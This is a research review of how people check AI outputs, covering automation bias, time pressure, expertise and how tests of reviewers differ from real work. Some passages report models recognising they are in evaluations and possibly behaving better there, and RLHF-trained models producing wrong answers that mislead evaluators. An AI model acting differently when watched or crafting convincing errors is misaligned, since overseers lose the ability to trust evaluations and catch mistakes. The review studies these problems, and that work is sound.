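### A programmer who reviews AI-written code

Programmers get much faster feedback on many of their judgements, because they can run the code and an automated test may expose an error within minutes. But a security hole or a design that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years, and by then the reviewer may have left or forgotten the decision. We should therefore expect programmers' expertise to be fractionated too, with more skill at predicting which code will fail its tests than which code an attacker will break into.

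Many of the valid cues are outside the code that the programmer is checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices (2026)* looks at a related job, in which developers check an AI's comments on code. Of the developers, 32% said the comments could be wrong because the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% because it lacked code or documentation from outside the proposed change. Programmers gain this knowledge by working on a project for years, so a newly hired expert doesn't have it.

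Some of what programmers learn about the AI goes out of date. A quarter of the developers added corrections from human reviewers to the AI's instructions or background material, so its typical mistakes may change even without a new model. A new model could also remove familiar warning signs. Sloppy variable names may suggest that a human author was careless, but a model can write faulty logic with tidy variable names.

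### A doctor who checks an AI reading of a scan

The doctor arguably most resembles the experts in NDM research. Tumours and aneurysms leave visible traces, which don't change when a hospital buys new software. The doctor may also have information that the AI lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which contextual information improved professional radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

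Doctors who screen for breast cancer get good feedback on scans they find suspicious, because a biopsy can show whether there is cancer. Feedback is slow when they see nothing wrong, because a missed cancer may be discovered only as an interval cancer, one found between a clear scan and the next appointment.

Even a doctor who learns that a patient later developed cancer can't assume that the first reading was wrong. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans from 119 Swiss cases of interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between screenings. They found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined 46 cases and classed 17% as false negatives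 and 41% as true negatives. The rest showed faint signs.

Doctors can also read a scan correctly and then follow an AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on breast images with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate.

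### Does experience protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes?

In radiology, experience seems to help mainly when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

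*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* supports the same conclusion. Without AI, inexperienced readers correctly called a scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI raised a false alarm on those scans, they were correct in only seven. Very experienced readers were correct in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so the exact numbers are weak evidence.

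Experience made no detectable difference in a much larger experiment with teachers. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece, who averaged about 20 years in the job. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and the others work that deserved 2. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

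Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (should be 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Mark too lenient (should be 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

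Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate that this increased the teachers' error by 22%, after adjusting for their characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted difference in average error is 0.2 points, or about 14%. The AI label had no detectable effect when the mark was lenient. But in every group the teachers' average error was well over a point, even though they had almost been given the answer. Their reluctance to change someone else's mark therefore mattered more than who they thought had given it.

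The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teaching experience. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. *Monash Business School's AI blind spot*, an article about the research, calls this one of the study's most striking findings. The paper presents it more cautiously because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

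This is compatible with the radiology results. Counting the correct answers on a checklist took no expertise, so 20 years of marking could offer little advantage. The experiment measured teachers' willingness to overrule a visibly wrong mark, whereas a reviewer at work must first notice the error. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people either rely on the AI more or think more independently. Each teacher also judged only one exercise, and every suggested mark was wrong, so a school can't use the results to estimate how many bad marks its staff would catch over a term.

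### Which laboratory results are likely to carry over?

Doctors resemble the NDM experts when they read the scan itself, and programmers do when they judge code whose failures show up quickly. A study that replaces them with students, or removes the patient's history or the rest of the project, will probably understate how well they do at work. Its estimate of a new interface's effect may also be wrong, since a highlight that an expert doesn't need might help a novice. Researchers studying these reviewers should test experienced people on realistic material. Even a good test can become partly outdated when the model changes, because the doctor can still read scans but what he has learned about the AI's weak spots may no longer be true.

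The contractor resembles these experts least. Without regular feedback, he has had little chance to develop unspoken skills that an artificial test would miss. A laboratory study in which ordinary people apply the same written policy to similar responses could therefore match his job more closely than a paper exercise matches a fire commander's. His employer should be wary of treating long service as proof of skill, and a test with known answers may be a better basis for choosing among contractors. The test's ranking of contractors is therefore more trustworthy than its hit rate, which can still shift with the workload and with how rare harmful responses are.

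## How are reviewers of AI outputs tested, and what do the tests leave out?

Researchers mostly test reviewers by asking them to check answers from a model that may know more than they do, to correct an AI's suggestions, or to label responses as harmful or safe. Labelling is closest to the work of contractors who flag chatbot responses. But labelling studies usually treat people's labels as the correct answers, so they don't show how often people are wrong.

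### Checking a model that may know more than the reviewer

As models improve, reviewers increasingly have to judge answers they could not have written themselves. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways a weaker judge, such as a person without specialist training, can check a stronger system. In an early study from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone.

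In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and doubted that people had become good at checking. On factual questions, people who got the right answer sent the chatbot fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the chatbot's when they didn't. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the chatbot alone, but it catches errors only on subjects the person already knows.

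A longer version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes two experiments that made this strategy harder to use. The first had 192 participants from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. Each participant answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Before the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

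Participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, then questioned GPT-3.5 and gave a new estimate. Half also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and earned £18.16 for a session of roughly an hour.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much accuracy improved.

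A participant who always accepted the model's original answer would have scored 75% without catching any errors. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (about 38%) answered it correctly. This overstates their skill, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the model argued for the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, asked someone else or apparently chose the opposite of what they meant. Only the other 40 participants, about a fifth of the total, found contradictions in the model's replies or used them to work out the answer.

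The second experiment gave people much more time and money. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had done well enough on a short version of the task. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read a long answer by GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, according to answers that specialists had verified.

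The freelancers earned $17.50 a question, or $840 in total, and those in a second wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For one item, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the verbs in the two options.

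These suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, so both groups did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer. People with the suggestions did significantly worse in the first wave, but the second wave showed no difference. Part of the problem was the suggestions themselves, since specialists thought only 39% of those that came with GPT-4's wrong answers would point a non-expert towards the truth.

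After doing their own research, participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

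That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Even an unbiased person who finds no evidence against a usually reliable source should trust it somewhat more, and will sometimes be wrong. To separate bias from reasonable trust, researchers would need to compare the participants with people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Only ten people worked without AI help, and the researchers recruited them separately from the randomised groups. Whatever the cause, an employer can't assume that giving reviewers more time for research will help them find the errors.

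These results may not apply to experts or to newer models. The freelancers' experience in law, medicine or invented languages had no detectable effect, but the study wasn't a test of professionals in those fields. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions, which helped some participants in the first experiment, may not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

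### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Many reviewers check facts that an AI has extracted from documents. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this task with 2,784 US residents on Prolific. The final version (Beck and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

Each participant saw ten tables from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. A figure above each table gave the emissions of a particular type in a particular year, "according to the AI". Participants had to accept the figure or flag it as incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, had written these figures, imitating the kinds of error that language models had made with similar tables. Experts had established the correct figures in an earlier project.

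Participants earned £1.95. They took about 55 seconds per table, and Beck and colleagues mention no time limit. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with an error. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, whether participants who flagged an error also had to type the correct figure, and whether the most accurate 10% would receive a 75p bonus. Neither the bonus nor whether the early suggestions were correct made a meaningful difference.

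People who had to type a correction missed more errors than people who only had to flag them, but they also wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the flag-only group, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to flag figures (a higher response criterion, in signal detection terms) without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. A company that tracked only accuracy might therefore not notice that its reviewers were missing more errors.

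Beck and colleagues also found that participants' attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had filled in a survey about these attitudes. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also wrongly flagged more correct figures. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

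The sceptics' advantage in accuracy also depends on how many of the suggested figures are wrong. Suppose a sceptic's hit rate and false alarm rate are both five percentage points higher than an enthusiast's. On the seven scored tables, the sceptic would be about 0.7 points more accurate, because errors outnumber correct figures by four to three. If only 2% of figures were wrong, the sceptic would be 4.8 points less accurate, despite catching more errors. A company that picked sceptics because they scored well on this test might get more false alarms than it expected.

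The type of error made a bigger difference than anything the researchers varied at random. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. On another table, the suggestion was correct, but seeing why took specialist knowledge of how companies account for the electricity they buy, and only 21% of participants got it right.

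The average hit rate in this test depends on how many errors of each type the researchers included, so it can't be applied directly to a job. An employer could get a better forecast by weighting the hit rate for each type of error by how often its own AI makes that type, provided that its staff understand the material about as well as the participants did.

### Labelling harmful responses

A test for the contractor who flags chatbot responses would compare people's labels with answers that don't depend on their own judgement. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this. Many recent studies ask people to label harmful responses, but they mostly use the labels to measure how well an AI system does the same task.

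*IndicSafe* (2026), a set of tests of how safely language models respond in South Asian languages, is a typical example. The researchers recruited 18 people who were fluent in English and at least one of the region's languages. These labellers marked each of 3,000 sampled responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and could explain why they found a case ambiguous. The sample was balanced across languages, models and types of harm. Written guidelines defined each label and gave examples. The description of the set-up gives no time limit or rate of pay.

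More than one person labelled some of the responses, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. The researchers then compared these labels with GPT-4o's judgments, made under nearly the same guidelines, and found fairly good agreement. The comparison shows how well GPT-4o can stand in for the labellers, but it doesn't measure the labellers' own hit rate.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) uses the same approach with two safety experts, who labelled 270 responses. An AI judge missed 26 that the experts considered harmful. The study's other figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The study reports a lower false negative rate of 9.6%, or one in ten violations, because it divides the 26 misses by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The experts' own miss rate is unknown.

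When human labels are the ground truth, a human mistake can be counted as an AI error. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a study of therapy chatbots, an AI judge flagged 52 cases for a risk of self-harm or harm to others. Human experts agreed with 21 of the flags, and the study counted the other 31 as false alarms. Many of them probably were, because the researchers preferred a judge that flagged too much to one that flagged too little. But if the experts missed a warning sign that the AI caught, that case would also be among the 31.

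Professional experience doesn't solve this problem. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers recruited licensed clinicians and checked their licences against official registers. The clinicians rated the safety of chatbot replies from 1 to 10, seeing only one simulated user message and its reply each time. Before comparing clinicians with one another and with an AI judge, the researchers subtracted each clinician's average rating from their scores. This is a sensible way to test whether people rank replies in the same order, but it removes differences in strictness, which at work would affect how many harmful replies get through.

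Researchers also tend to remove or resolve the hard cases. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety filter, removed 22 cases as ambiguous and 43 as unrealistic. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two doctoral researchers in computer science discussed the ambiguous responses, under 1% of the total, and labelled them non-harmful. Both choices are reasonable for testing software, because such tests need clear answers. But a reviewer who took the same tests would face few of the cases that are most difficult at work.

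Harm labels can rarely be checked against outside evidence, as a diagnosis can be checked against a biopsy. Asking more people to label doesn't create an independent standard. *RASET* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, used the majority vote of three of its authors as the "human gold label" for each of 150 responses.

### Who takes part in these studies

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, published since 2018, of whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of these used lay people or crowd workers, and many gave them tasks that had nothing to do with their expertise. In seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI.

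Lay people are a better substitute for the chatbot contractor than for a radiologist. Simulating the AI lets researchers choose which errors people see, but invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Beck and colleagues reduced this risk by copying the types of error that real models had made.

The order of events also differs. In 20 of the 22 studies, people made their own decision first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. This makes it easy to measure how much the advice influenced them. But most reviewers, like the chatbot contractor, see the AI's output first and may never form an independent judgement.

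This order also affects which mistakes the researchers count. Ten studies used measures that include only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, such as how often people stick with a correct decision when the AI's advice is wrong. If a person and the AI both start with the same wrong answer, the case isn't counted, although at work it would be a missed error. A reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI could therefore score well on these measures and still let many errors through.

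### How the tests compare with natural settings

None of the designs reproduces many of the eight features that Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly found in the settings where experts work. The ratings below are rough, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Feature | Answers from a stronger model (Recchia and colleagues, second experiment) | AI suggestions (Beck and colleagues) | Harm labelling (*IndicSafe*) |
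|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly structured problem | Partly present: two fixed answers, but people choose what to research | Absent | Partly present: fixed labels, but people must interpret the text |
| Incomplete, unreliable or changing information | Partly present: the AI and websites may be wrong | Partly present: the AI may be wrong | Partly present: people have only the text to go on |
| Vague or conflicting goals | Absent | Absent | Partly present: some responses are borderline |
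| Repeated actions with feedback | Partly present: one search can guide the next | Absent | Absent |
| Time pressure | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| High stakes for the person deciding | Partly present: some people earn $15 per correct answer | Absent: the bonus is 75p | Absent |
| Several people involved | Absent | Absent | Partly present: a senior reviewer settles labels |
| Organisational goals and rules | Absent | Partly present: written rules | Partly present: written guidelines |

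Leaving a working condition out of a test matters only if the reviewer's job includes that condition. The chatbot contractor reads text that doesn't change and may work mostly alone, so a test without shifting conditions or teamwork loses little. The same test would be a worse match for a hospital where several doctors discuss a scan. For the contractor, the more serious omissions are the quota, the loosely worded policy and the employer's demand for both speed and accuracy.

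The tests also leave out the choice of what to check, because participants judge every item they see, one after another. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave participants more choice. People with a background in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to look for grading errors in 82 student answers that an AI had graded, with sample solutions provided. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Some instead concentrated on borderline cases or on answers where they thought the AI had probably awarded too many points. Afterwards, participants asked for a clearer idea of their role.

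This was a design workshop that didn't measure hit rates, so it can't show which approach worked best. But it shows that overseeing an AI can involve deciding where to look, a skill the other tests don't measure. Faas and colleagues also argue that research on oversight has neglected motivation, even though people may have to monitor a system for long periods and find it monotonous. The emissions task, by contrast, took about nine minutes.

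The tests also contain far more errors than many reviewers see at work. GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the freelancers' questions, and four of the seven scored emissions figures were wrong. In the study with two safety experts, about 72% of the responses were harmful.

### Are the test items like real AI outputs?

Even a test with a realistic quota and policy could mislead if its items differ from what the AI produces at work. Researchers often collect items by giving a model prompts they wrote themselves, and some models now recognise when they may be in a test. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties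 that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the responses researchers collect may contain fewer or different faults than the responses users receive. A reviewer tested on the collected responses could then score well but be unprepared for the faults that appear at work. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

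These figures come from tests designed to reveal bad behaviour, so they shouldn't be applied to every item in every study. Extracting emissions figures from a table gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. The concern is greater for harm labelling, where researchers often write deliberately provocative prompts. Companies can avoid this problem by taking test items from real conversations, like those OpenAI's contractors already read for Project Lily.

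A simpler fault in items written by an AI is that their labels can be wrong. *SITO* contains pairs of similar messages, one harmful and the other meant to be harmless. In a first version, an AI judge rated 38 of the 71 supposedly harmless messages written by Google's Gemini as still containing the harmful element, compared with 4 of 90 written by Claude. The author had the faulty messages rewritten and then reviewed many of the cases by hand. Without these corrections, a reviewer who correctly flagged one of the faulty messages would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

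### What laboratory studies can show

Laboratory studies have an advantage over most workplace records because researchers can choose items whose answers they know. Beck and colleagues planted the errors in their study, so they could calculate that people caught 82% of spelling errors and 31% of errors about the rules.

Random assignment is just as useful. Suppose a company requires typed corrections only for complicated documents and finds that reviewers flag fewer errors in them. The typing could be responsible, or the errors could be harder to see. In the emissions study, the participants who had to type were randomly chosen, and everyone saw the same tables. With 2,784 participants, the difference in flagging was therefore very likely caused by the typing.

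Sometimes researchers can't get workplace records. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. "Getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible," says Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author. Without recommendations, participants showed little bias. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them around 90% of the time. Because the researchers set the level of bias, they could tell that the recommendations were changing people's choices. In a company's records, a manager who agreed with a biased AI might have made the same choice without it.

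These strengths help most with predicting the effect of a change, though the size of the effect may differ at work. Typing a figure took the participants little time in a short task without a quota, and Beck and colleagues suspect that it would feel more burdensome over a longer session. A reviewer with 29 seconds per response would have a stronger reason to let a doubtful response pass. A company could reasonably expect a similar requirement to reduce flagging among its own reviewers, but it would have to measure by how much.

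## What does time pressure do to people who check AI outputs?

The chatbot reviewer with 1,000 responses a day has about 29 seconds for each one. Giving reviewers less time generally makes them less accurate, but how much accuracy drops and which mistakes become more common depend on how they save time.

### Two ways to save time

Psychologists call the general pattern the speed-accuracy trade-off. In many tasks, a person's sensitivity (d′, the ability to tell harmful from harmless) is close to zero at first, then climbs quickly and levels off. A common way to write this is

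d′(*t*) = *D* × (1 − e^(−(*t* − *t*₀)/*τ*))

where *t* is the time spent on an item, *t*₀ is the time before the person has taken in anything useful, *D* is the best they could do with unlimited time, and *τ* sets how slowly they get there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 2.1, *t*₀ is 5 seconds and *τ* is 15 seconds, and that the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses at any speed. The reviewer then catches 78% of harmful responses when given 60 seconds per response, 66% when given 30 seconds and 40% when given 15. Cutting the time from 60 to 30 seconds lowers the catch rate by 12 percentage points, and cutting it from 30 to 15 lowers it by another 26.

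A hurried reviewer can also save time by accepting some of the AI's outputs without really judging them. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 responses, 20 of them harmful.

| How the reviewer spends the time | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds on every response | 16 | 98 |
| 30 seconds on every response | 13 | 98 |
| 60 seconds on a random half, the rest accepted unread | 8 | 49 |

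The last two rows take the same total time. Judging everything quickly works better here because the first 30 seconds on a response help more than the second 30. But the senior colleague who receives the flags would see half as many false alarms from the reviewer who skips some responses, and might think that reviewer was better.

Only skipping the judgment counts as automation bias, since a person who judges quickly is still judging. The two problems need different remedies, because more time per item helps people who judge quickly but does little for those who have got used to accepting whatever the AI produces.

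### When the AI's advice comes first

Most experiments on time pressure use an AI that gives advice, and people save time by taking it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people on Prolific to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, so they needed no medical knowledge. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

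In the main experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer covered the session, and another counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers. Participants could overrun without penalty. A second-best medicine earned half a mark. Each cell below shows the figure without timers, then the figure with them.

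| AI help | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Faulty recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Advice shown with the question | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Without AI, people's accuracy fell 15 points when they hurried. With advice shown alongside the question, they sped up nearly as much and their accuracy fell only three points, but they followed 59% of the faulty recommendations, up from 41% when they weren't hurrying. The drop was small because the AI was usually right, so following it more often also led them to more correct answers. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%.

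Some of the extra agreement may not be automation bias. Swaroop and colleagues counted every answer that matched a faulty recommendation, and a hurried person could have picked the same second-best medicine without help.

A company that compared the two ways of showing advice in an unhurried test would have found little reason to prefer either, and could have missed how they differ under time pressure. Without timers, the two designs did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or the share of faulty recommendations followed. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster but followed significantly more of the faulty recommendations.

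In an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues summarise, people always answered before seeing the AI's answer. Less time for the first answer did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, and less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. One explanation for both studies' results is that hurried people stick with whichever answer they have first. If so, someone reviewing a chatbot's responses is at more risk of relying too much on the AI than someone who forms an opinion first, because the reviewer always starts with the AI's response.

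### Bonuses, deductions and a 30-second limit

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared time pressure with financial pressure. In the study, 302 crowdworkers decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Each worker judged 24 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on half of them.

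Workers earned 50 cents for each correct answer on eight of the reviews. On another eight, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. On the remaining eight, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Workers averaged about 30 seconds per review without the time limit, so it should have been fairly easy to meet. They averaged about 20 seconds with the limit, so the visible clock made them hurry more than they had to, and their accuracy fell slightly.

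Some workers also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, either as highlighted words or as a short text by ChatGPT. Under the time limit, both groups became less likely to correct a wrong judgement when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a correct judgement when the AI was wrong. The drops were statistically significant only in the group that saw ChatGPT's texts.

The hurried groups took less of the AI's good advice, which suggests that they had become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried workers relied heavily on the AI, and one worker said of the timed reviews that they "just went with it". But heavier reliance alone would have led workers to take more of the good advice as well.

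An unhurried test of the ChatGPT texts would also have misled a company. Without extra pressure, the texts helped workers take good advice and reject bad advice. Time limits and deductions each cancelled this benefit, although workers with the texts were still somewhat more accurate overall.

The threat of losing money made workers spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice, but hardly changed their accuracy. This result is weak evidence about penalties in general, because extra effort can't help much when people don't know what to look for. Extra time is more likely to help someone who does know, such as a doctor reading a scan.

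### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Professionals also rely on AI more under time pressure, though the effect in the best available study is modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. Just over half had more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task pathologists normally do by eye. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with figures from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

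Without AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the average error rose from 11.7 to 12.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI may have reduced the countdown's effect, but the study was too small to establish this.

The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it). Reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Whether this added reliance helps or hurts depends on whether the AI is right.

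Rosbach and colleagues counted the clearest cases of automation bias, in which someone was right alone but wrong after seeing bad advice. An estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, which the researchers see as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, the 8.4-point gap has a standard error of about six points, so chance could easily explain it.

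The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the miss rate among faulty recommendations must be higher. However, nobody made the estimates twice without AI, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they judged the same image a little differently two weeks later.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues warned in an earlier report on this experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), that participants may have been less careful than at work, partly because they didn't see patients' clinical background. The 2026 paper cites an older experiment outside medicine in which time limits made people depend more on automation, and another in which people depended on it less.

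### A deadline for a whole project

A countdown on every item is an unusual form of time pressure. Programmers, for example, are more likely to have a deadline for a whole piece of work. For *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) hired 40 freelance programmers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the rest four.

The researchers recorded the programmers' screens and keystrokes, then used GPT-5.2 to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that the AI saved, (*m* − *n*)/*m*, where *m* is the estimate and *n* is the number of steps the programmer took. A programmer who took 100 steps on a job estimated to need 150 without AI scores 0.33.

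The one-hour group averaged 0.45 and the four-hour group 0.31. Programmers with one hour reused the AI's output almost unchanged in 26% of their interactions with it, compared with 12% for those with four hours. They rejected its output in 16% of interactions, compared with 23% for the four-hour group.

The hurried programmers seem to have saved time by accepting the AI's code, but the evidence is partly circular. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and ran the experiment to validate their reliance score. None of the older measures they tried, such as the share of the code that came from the AI, differed significantly between the groups. The study also doesn't show whether the hurried programmers let more faults through, because reusing code is a mistake only if the code is bad. Programmers with higher scores showed a weak tendency to know less about how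 their own program worked, which could make later faults harder to find.

### Answers that look right for three minutes

How many errors a hurried reviewer misses also depends on how convincing the errors are. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long text. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The outputs came from small models, now long out of date, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve.

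RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but people accepted more of their wrong answers afterwards. On programs, the share they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. On texts, where the researchers tried two versions of the training, it rose from 41% to 65% with one and from 47% to 70% with the other.

Evaluators tended to check programs by running a few simple tests or looking for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, which helps explain the change for programs. After RLHF, wrong programs passed the simple tests more often, contained fewer of the faults evaluators looked for, and were harder to read. When the researchers instead trained models to be correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

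Everyone who did the same task had the same time limit, so we can't tell from the study how much of the problem came from haste. More time might have helped with the texts, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Most people would need well over ten minutes to read one, but the evaluators had only three and used them all. For programs, they used about nine of the ten minutes allowed.

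Miss rates are hard to forecast because they can change when the model does. Evaluators missed far more errors after the model was trained with RLHF than before, although they had the same time limit and were comparably diligent. A company that measures its reviewers at 30 seconds per response would have to measure them again when the model changes, especially if it trains the new model on hurried people's approvals.

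### Do experts lose less than novices?

Naturalistic decision-making researchers would expect experienced people to cope better with time pressure than novices. Experienced people can recognise a typical situation very quickly, as the recognition-primed decision model describes, while novices have to work through the possibilities.

Chess is a good test of this because people play the same game at very different speeds. *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) compared masters with weaker club players in normal games and in fast games with about six seconds per move. Speed reduced the quality of the weaker players' moves more than the masters', as the recognition model predicts.

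Results from much larger collections of games suggest the opposite. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) examined games from an online server and world championship matches, and found that the higher-rated player won less reliably when players had less time. If time pressure harmed strong players' play less than weak players', rating differences should have predicted results better in fast games.

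The two findings can both be true, since one concerns the quality of moves and the other who won. When both players make more blunders, luck affects the result more, even if the stronger player still makes fewer of them. But the second finding makes it hard to claim that expertise generally protects people from time pressure. Strong players seem to depend on slow calculation as well as recognition.

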